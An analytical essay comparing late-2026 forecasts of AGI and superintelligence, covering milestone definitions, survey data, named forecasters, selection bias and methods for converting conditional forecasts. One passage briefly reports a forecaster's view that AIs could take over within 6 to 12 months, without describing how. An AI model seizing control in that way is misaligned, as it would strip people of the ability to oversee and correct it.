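# Comparing expert timelines for superintelligence and judging which are too early or too late

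## What a superintelligence timeline is, and what makes one too early or too late

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence timeline is a forecast of when somebody will first build it. Most forecasters estimate that date by forecasting earlier milestones. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across most cognitive work.

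Forecasts available in late 2026 differ widely. In November the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, moved its dates sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, according to the February 2026 figures in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports a large 2023 survey in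 which AI researchers put the full automation of labour, the point at which every occupation could run without humans, at 2116.

Each of these dates refers to a different event, and none is for superintelligence itself. Judging whether a date is too early or too late requires knowing which event it refers to and what kind of date the forecaster gave.

### One forecast, several dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the years when superintelligence might arrive. A single date is one point on that distribution, and forecasters report different points. The median is the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence has arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. The 10% to 90% range runs from the year by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance to the year by which they give a 90% chance, so it leaves a 20% chance outside the range.

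These points can lie decades apart. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, took as an example the spread that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then gave for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median year was 2030. His 10% to 90% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved earlier with the rest of the group.)

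The spread is lopsided because the event cannot happen before today, which leaves little room on the early side, while any of several obstacles could delay it for decades. Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of an AI company's coding, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), had the same shape, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The tails are longer for superintelligence. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* read the group's 10% to 90% ranges as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland.

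Newspapers have already confused a most likely year with a median. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote a scenario around the year they then thought most likely, though their medians were later (2028 for Kokotajlo, 2031 for Lifland). When the group released a new model that December, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings and reported a delay. AI Futures Project pointed out in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that those settings were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to the end of 2030, but readers could not have worked out by how much from those articles. Ord expects more confusion of this kind once 2027 has passed, because most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

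### The milestones

The table lists five milestones that recur in the debate, in rough order of difficulty. For each milestone, the last column gives an illustrative task that a system could fail while still meeting the definition, but would need to do to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Definition | A task it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI at roughly human level across most cognitive work | Mend a burst pipe in a stranger's kitchen for less than a plumber charges |
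| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Choose an AI laboratory's next experiments better than the world's best researchers would |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Argue a hard appeal as well as the best appellate lawyers |
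| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Beat the best diagnosticians by twice the margin by which they beat the median doctor |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | |

The ratio in the diagnosis example comes from the AI Futures Project, which defines "much better" to mean that a superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

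The order is rough. HLMI covers plumbing and TED-AI does not, so a TED-AI could arrive before robots can do plumbing well. HLMI is low in the table because it is measured against ordinary workers, but anyone who reads "every task" strictly will include frontier AI research and move HLMI above SAR. An older survey also used the name HLMI for an easier milestone, machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues list that version in their catalogue of definitions.

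Experts also disagree about whether SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it would, because a company would use its SAR to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that progress may stall on work outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, so evidence of faster AI research cannot show that superintelligence is near.

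Even a definition that looks precise can cover milestones that are years apart. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra proposes judging AI by what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans were removed. At *adequacy*, the AIs could just barely keep producing. At *parity*, losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans. At *supremacy*, output would rise without the humans, as in chess, where a human partner is now only a hindrance. Cotra guesses that adequacy and parity may be a couple of years apart in AI research.

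The test shows that SAR is defined inconsistently. The table's wording, which follows Lifland and colleagues, comes close to parity, but in their December 2025 description, a SAR makes all human researchers obsolete, which taken literally means supremacy.

AGI is defined even more loosely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is much stricter than "roughly human level". Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that existing systems already count as AGI.

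### In the laboratory, in use, and in the world

A capability can exist inside one company before many people use it, and many people can use it before society visibly changes. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: someone develops the capability, organisations build it into their products and work, and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

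It is hard to know how long the gaps will last. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The factory example shows that long gaps are possible, but it is a poor guide to how long they will last for AI.

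The definition of superintelligence concerns only capability, so a system could meet it while locked in a single data centre. Other definitions combine capability with other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale, so a system that a company built and kept private would not count, and its question treats AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. Mowshowitz lists further events that people conflate when they discuss "timelines", including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the moment when AIs are visibly in charge.

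### Four verdicts

A timeline can only be "too early" or "too late" relative to current evidence. An early date is *plausibly ambitious* if each condition it needs has real support in that evidence, and *too ambitious* if at least one has none. A late date is *reasonably cautious* if it depends on an obstacle or slowdown about as large as the evidence supports, and *overly conservative* if it depends on a larger one.

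Whether a timeline is too early or too late depends on both the date and the probability assigned to it. Mowshowitz, for example, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline are overreacting, but that anyone who gives it no meaningful chance is clearly mistaken.

Ord argues that well-informed people have disagreed for so long that the right response is a broad probability distribution, rather than taking sides between early and late dates. His own distribution, for AI that transforms the world, has a median of 2038 and a 10% to 90% range of 3 to 100 years. This seems right as a warning against narrow forecasts. But even a broad distribution assigns probabilities that evidence can show to be too high or too low, such as the roughly one-in-five chance Ord gives to the next five years.

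### What one outcome can settle

A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast gave it a probability of 0% or 100%. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 73% chance that 2028 would end without a TED-AI, so that outcome would hardly refute him.

An outcome can shift trust between forecasters. For example, a bold forecaster might give a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027, and a cautious one 10%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the bold forecaster gave that outcome 40% and the cautious one 90%, so the odds shift towards the cautious forecaster by a factor of 90/40, or 2.25. A reader who initially trusted both equally should now put 69% on the cautious forecaster, which is only a modest preference. If the milestone does arrive, the odds shift towards the bold forecaster by a factor of 60/10, or 6.

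A result counts more against a forecast if the forecaster gave it almost no chance. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Then METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published estimates for the AI company Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took these to imply a factor of 1.7 and looked for faults in their model. The result is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and METR's range for the total speed-up, from all causes, was 1.3 to 3.

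Forecasters are usually judged by scoring many of their forecasts for calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty should happen. Superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and we have to use forecasters' records on nearer-term questions instead.

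### The criteria

Six criteria lead from a forecast to a verdict, and they apply to early and late dates alike.

1. The forecast names an event definite enough that two people who disagree could later settle whether it has happened.
2. Its probabilities are coherent: they never fall as the deadline moves later, and two ways of asking the same thing get similar answers.
3. The forecaster, or at least the method, has done well on earlier questions about AI.
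4. The date fits the measured pace of AI progress, or the forecaster explains why the measurements mislead.
5. The forecaster names the obstacles that matter and estimates how many years each will cost.
6. The forecaster states in advance which observations would refute the forecast.

Many forecasts can't be judged too early or too late because they don't define the event they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". The report grades its own predictions every year, which is rare, but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this one has no definition to grade it against. Precise definitions have drawbacks too. When a reader of *Broad Timelines* asked for measurable milestones, Ord answered that these make forecasters consider side issues, such as whether the last 1% of remote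 jobs will stay human for legal reasons, and that forecasters must then work out separately how the milestone relates to what they care about. A forecaster may reasonably prefer a vaguer event, but the forecast will be harder to grade.

Even a whole profession's forecasts can be inconsistent. The researchers who put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, at 2047 put full automation of labour at 2116. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions.

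Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. A good record may not carry over to every kind of question. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who foresaw AI's capabilities did much worse at predicting the politics and culture around it, so their record is better evidence of when a capability will exist than of when society will change.

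The measured pace of AI progress does not settle a date by itself either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ mainly over how much benchmark scores show about how close HLMI is. Someone with Erdil's view can accept every measurement but still has to explain what the measurements miss. Obstacles also need further argument. Tadepalli raises the possibility of a shortage of data from fields outside AI research, but this supports a late date only with an estimate of how long the data would take to gather.

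Sarma and colleagues write that the assumptions behind longer timelines would have to change if AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own, or if more than half of AI research were automated. Mowshowitz comes close to naming an observation that would refute early dates. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing near a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

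## What experts predict in late 2026

Forecasts of human-level AI and superintelligence depend heavily on who makes them. Researchers who publish papers on AI predicted some of the latest dates, though they did so in 2023. People who run AI companies or work full-time on the dangers of AI tend to predict the earliest.

### Published AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023, so its results are now three years old. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, roughly 15% of those contacted. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Their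 combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The previous year's survey had put the 50% date at 2060.

The 2047 figure is the year in which the average of all respondents' probability curves crossed 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to those three points.

The forecast also depends on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by set years. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. That gap is wider than the 13 years the overall forecast had moved since 2022. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they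 joined it. At a constant rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the earlier forecast. Most respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, so a constant rate may be too slow.

Grace and colleagues asked about something close to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Counting from 2047, that places superintelligence well into the second half of the century. According to 80,000 Hours, the surveyed AI researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI could do their own job by 2033. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027.

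For these surveys, the date of the responses matters more than who responded. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, but Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Forecasts did differ by background, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest.

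The age of the survey is a bigger problem, because 2047 is what AI researchers thought in late 2023 and may not be what they think today. Their date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the twelve months or so that included the launch of ChatGPT, so it may have moved again since. Respondents expected long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, to take AI 27 years, but AI helped to prove one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, after three. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a later wave from 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon".

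### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more recent, and it surveys the same people repeatedly. It has about 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies.

In its survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI using its own strict definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

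The experts' three dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so they make the panel look more confident of an early arrival than it is. The question also requires panellists to predict each other's judgments. Somebody who thinks that AGI will exist in 2035, but that colleagues will deny it until 2040, should answer 2040. The main text of the institute's report defines the milestone by comparing AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote uses a harder standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

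The closest the panel came to forecasting superintelligence was a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20.

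Some evidence suggests that the panel's timelines are too late. In an earlier wave of the survey, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress. In the spring of 2026, the panel also forecast METR's task time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

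The panel's record of underestimating AI's benchmark results weakens the case for treating it as the neutral middle of the debate. It doesn't prove that the 2050 date is too late, since a panellist may expect AI to do well on tests and badly at jobs. The panel's experts also disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping substantially to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

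### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus lets anyone forecast, and it has separate questions on "weakly general" AI, general AI and superintelligence. Its figures from the summer or autumn of 2026, before the November updates, gave a 50% chance of weakly general AI by September 2027 and of general AI by November 2030. The middle half of the distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For superintelligence, forecasters predict how many months after weakly general AI it will arrive. The median was 28 months, and the middle half ran from about 8 months to almost 10 years.

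*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median forecast of autumn 2027 in October 2025. That date hardly moved over the following year, while the date for general AI, which had been June 2033, moved about two and a half years earlier.

Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. This is partly because medians of separate questions do not simply add up, and because only 357 people answered the question on superintelligence, against about 1,900 for general AI. The definitions probably explain more. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's definition of general AI requires broad robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics can delay it even if AI is already better than people at desk work. The definition is too easy in another respect. It doesn't require long projects or new scientific insight,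 so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Answers to another Metaculus question suggest that some forecasters have a fairly modest AGI in mind. The 35 people who answered expect the world economy to grow by about 7% a year five years after AGI. That would be very fast by today's standards, but it is hard to reconcile with superintelligence arriving soon after AGI, unless they expect its economic effects to spread slowly.

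80,000 Hours also suspects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI, which would make their predicted dates earlier. Two small groups of superforecasters show how large this effect could be. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with no special knowledge of AI gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Greater interest in AI may explain much of this gap of almost two decades, but so may greater knowledge of AI or the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts.

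### People who work on AI risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees by what year they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. Half answered between 2031 and 2036, and nobody gave a year after 2045. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030.

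The definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents said this made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

This group probably leans early, because a person who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to build a career around preparing for it and is unlikely to be invited. This selection also narrows the spread of answers, so the agreement on the early 2030s is weaker evidence than it looks. People who enter AI forecasting contests select themselves in a similar way. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that entrants in a 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The organisers also called that milestone HLMI, but it excludes physical work, which the 2023 survey's HLMI included.

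### Named forecasters

Individuals usually explain their reasons more fully than survey respondents do, and some publish new dates every few months.

The AI Futures Project has shortened its timelines the most. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive during 2027, and they named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason.

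Kokotajlo has an unusually long record of forecasts. AI Futures Project lists his median date for AGI as 2029 in early 2022, 2027 from the end of that year until January 2025, and 2028 in February 2025. It later moved back to 2030 before moving earlier again. A forecaster who always thought AGI was seven years away would have gone from 2029 to 2033 over this period. Kokotajlo's dates have stayed between 2027 and 2030, so his forecast has not receded with each passing year, though the dates could still all be wrong.

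In late November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they differ mainly over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, assuming AI companies do not slow down substantially, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

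In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years to one particular route, in which AIs extract far more progress from a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. He thinks current evidence doesn't justify high confidence that such a loop would last long. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research fully, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of training data to disappear quickly after that.

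Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades, but his median for full automation is now 2040, 14 years away. His expectations for 2027 are also high: AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and AI that controls robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed on, and both think either probability is high enough that a serious plan is necessary.

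Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about a possible takeover, which need not coincide with superintelligence, so it does not belong in a list of median dates.

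### Sceptics

Prominent sceptics often dispute the method rather than offer a rival date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that language models learn patterns in text but lack the internal model of the physical world that even simple animals have. On this view, making the models bigger will not give them one. *AGI Forecasting*, a newsletter from January 2026, summarises the argument and quotes him as saying that progress "almost always takes longer" than people predict.

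If LeCun is right, forecasts that extrapolate from the progress of current models are too early. How much too early depends on how long researchers take to find the missing ingredient. A sceptic who expects them to find it in three years should still have a fairly short timeline. The argument also needs testing against newer systems, because the newsletter's example is GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Erdil's objection is about how far automated research can go without more chips and data. It is easier to quantify because he attaches probabilities to it.

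### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies seldom give a date and a definition together. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman gave no date, and Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that the term has no agreed threshold. Altman had been more specific in January 2025, when he thought somebody would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, was similarly vague in November 2026. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reports his view that superintelligence is on its way and that 2027 could change humanity's future.

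Others gave dates in 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI with all human cognitive capabilities in perhaps five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end of that range. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028, and put the chance that it would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Because Musk's last figure expresses near certainty, a single outcome could refute it, if people could agree on how to measure the intelligence of all humans combined.

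These statements are old enough that the speakers may have changed their minds. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts the published medians of named forecasters, shows Amodei's median moving later during 2025.

Company leaders have a financial interest in predicting early dates, because the prospect of superintelligence attracts investors, customers and staff. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that marketing is part of the motive behind some of the boldest predictions. People who expected little from AI are also unlikely to found or lead an AI company. But leaders see models before the public does, and 80,000 Hours, which takes their incentive to hype seriously, still ranks them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

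METR's November report, for which it studied Anthropic from the inside, offers some evidence of how much such access is worth. Its estimates led independent forecasters to change their dates within days. Mowshowitz complained that they should have changed them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the pace of their internal work. So the companies had relevant information that many outsiders had discounted too heavily, though outsiders were right to want confirmation from somebody with less to gain.

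Access to unreleased models should count most in forecasts of the next year or two. Someone with access can see what the public will soon be able to use, but learns little about whether progress will stall in 2032. Amodei is therefore better placed to judge what AI will do in 2027 than Hassabis is to choose between 2030 and 2035.

Financial interest does not always push in one direction. In the December podcast, Altman also said that AI's ability to improve itself will need limits on "how fast and how far" it may go, and such limits would bind OpenAI. But warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises it. Critics of the companies have their own stakes. The AI Futures Project's best-known work has 2027 in its title, so the group's reputation benefits if that year proves important. However, the group publicly moved its dates later during 2025, when the evidence seemed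 to point that way, which is a reason to trust that its latest move also follows the evidence.

### How selection shapes the picture

People close to AI development tend to predict earlier dates for superintelligence. This may be because they know more, or because they entered the field already expecting fast progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a partial test. In its first three waves, in 2025, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists question by question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce around 5%. Profession therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement. Working at a leading AI company might still matter, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of the five the institute names. But the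 more likely filter is a prior interest in AGI, which Metaculus forecasters, the summit's guests and contest entrants share.

Forecasters who predict early dates also influence each other and react to the same news. FutureSearch names five forecasts that moved later during 2025, including Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, and only one that moved earlier. All the forecasters it tracks who updated their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. When ten forecasters move together after one METR report, a reader gains roughly one new piece of evidence, not ten. The same caution applies to late dates. The superforecasters and experts on the panel agree closely, but they use much the same public benchmarks, and their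 most recent AGI forecasts were made before November.

The table lists each forecast and the event it refers to. "Early" and "late" in the last column describe the likely direction of bias, not whether the date is wrong.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast | Likely slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Late, because of the survey's age |
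| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Late: underestimated recent benchmarks |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Probably late, for similar reasons |
| Metaculus users | Summer or autumn 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 50% by November 2030 | Early through interest in AI; the robotics condition makes the date later |
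| Metaculus users | Summer or autumn 2026 | Superintelligence | Median of 28 months after weakly general AI | Early; few forecasters |
| AI risk leaders at the summit | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 | Early: chosen for work on AI risk |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Early: reputation tied to 2027 |
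| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Early, for the same reason |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Same; also full automation | Around 20% before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Unclear: works at an AI company but doubts a fast explosion |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | Unclear |
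| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months | A warning, not a median |
| Altman | December 2026 | The "singularity" | Near, no date | Early: financial interest |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 | Early: financial interest |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Early: financial interest |
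| Musk | December 2024 | AI exceeds all humans combined | About 100% by 2030 | Early: financial interest |
| LeCun | January 2026 | Human-level AI | Later than predicted, no date | Late if current methods can supply what he says is missing |

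## Putting different forecasts into the same terms

Two forecasts are comparable only if they describe the same event, assume the same conditions and give a probability for the same date. Comparing and combining forecasts takes five steps: matching the events, removing or stating any conditions, converting each forecast into cumulative probabilities (the chance that the event has happened by a given year), comparing these at fixed dates, and finally combining them. The order matters because averaging too early mixes answers to different questions.

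### Matching the event

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 2047 and full automation of labour for 2116, 69 years later, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

The questions differed in more than one word. Only respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question on full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

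Some respondents may also have misread the question. Both versions asked when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Sarma and colleagues had time to study the wording, yet they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents hurrying through a survey could easily have made the same mistake.

The condition about science probably explains only part of the gap. The published curves give HLMI about a 52% chance by 2051 and full automation 20%. If the two are the same event and disruption accounts for the whole difference, respondents must have seen at least a 60% chance of a setback to science big enough to delay automation past 2051. The survey didn't ask about this, but that would be a very pessimistic view. Question order and different readings of the questions seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

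The format of a question also matters. Respondents who named years gave earlier forecasts than those who gave probabilities for set years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same gap in the raw answers. The median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities gave it only 30%. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts. A forecast given as a year may look earlier than one given as a probability, even if the two people believe the same thing.

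If 2047 and 2116 are answers to the same question, they can't both be right, and there is no way to tell from the survey which is closer to what the researchers thought. Most of them may have had no settled view. Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one, weights them equally and takes the median response, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Pooling the answers prevents people from picking whichever date suits them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier HLMI date, and the seventh gave both. But the pooled median of 2073 depends on the equal weighting and hides how unstable the answers were. It seems better to keep both dates and treat the gap between them as a measure of how little we can conclude from this survey.

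### Removing or stating the conditions

Many published dates hold only if something else happens. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a good example, because it also supplies the number needed to remove the condition. The median expert told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was an 80% chance of AGI, as judged by most of the panel, before 2100, and the dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 apply only if that happens. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives the unconditional forecast:

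- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the median is about 2057. If the panel had given AGI only a 45% chance before 2100, there would be no median year this century, however early the conditional dates were.

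This calculation is approximate, because the 80% and the conditional dates are medians of separate questions and may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. If the second and third panellists swapped their answers about 2050, the median would be exactly 40%. The shortcut works well when people who doubt that AGI will arrive also expect it to come late, which seems likely but is not guaranteed. If the individual answers are available, it is better to multiply each person's two chances first and then take the median.

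The AI Futures Project's forecasts have a different condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 on that condition. They didn't say how likely a slowdown is, so readers have to supply their own figure. For illustration, a reader who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule out TED-AI before 2028 would lower the range to 26–49%.

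Multiplying works here because the date is so close. A slowdown may only delay TED-AI, so the full calculation adds a second term, the chance of a slowdown times the chance that TED-AI still arrives by the date. That term is close to zero for 2027, but for 2050 it could nearly cancel the reduction from multiplying, because a three-year pause in the 2020s would hardly change what exists by mid-century.

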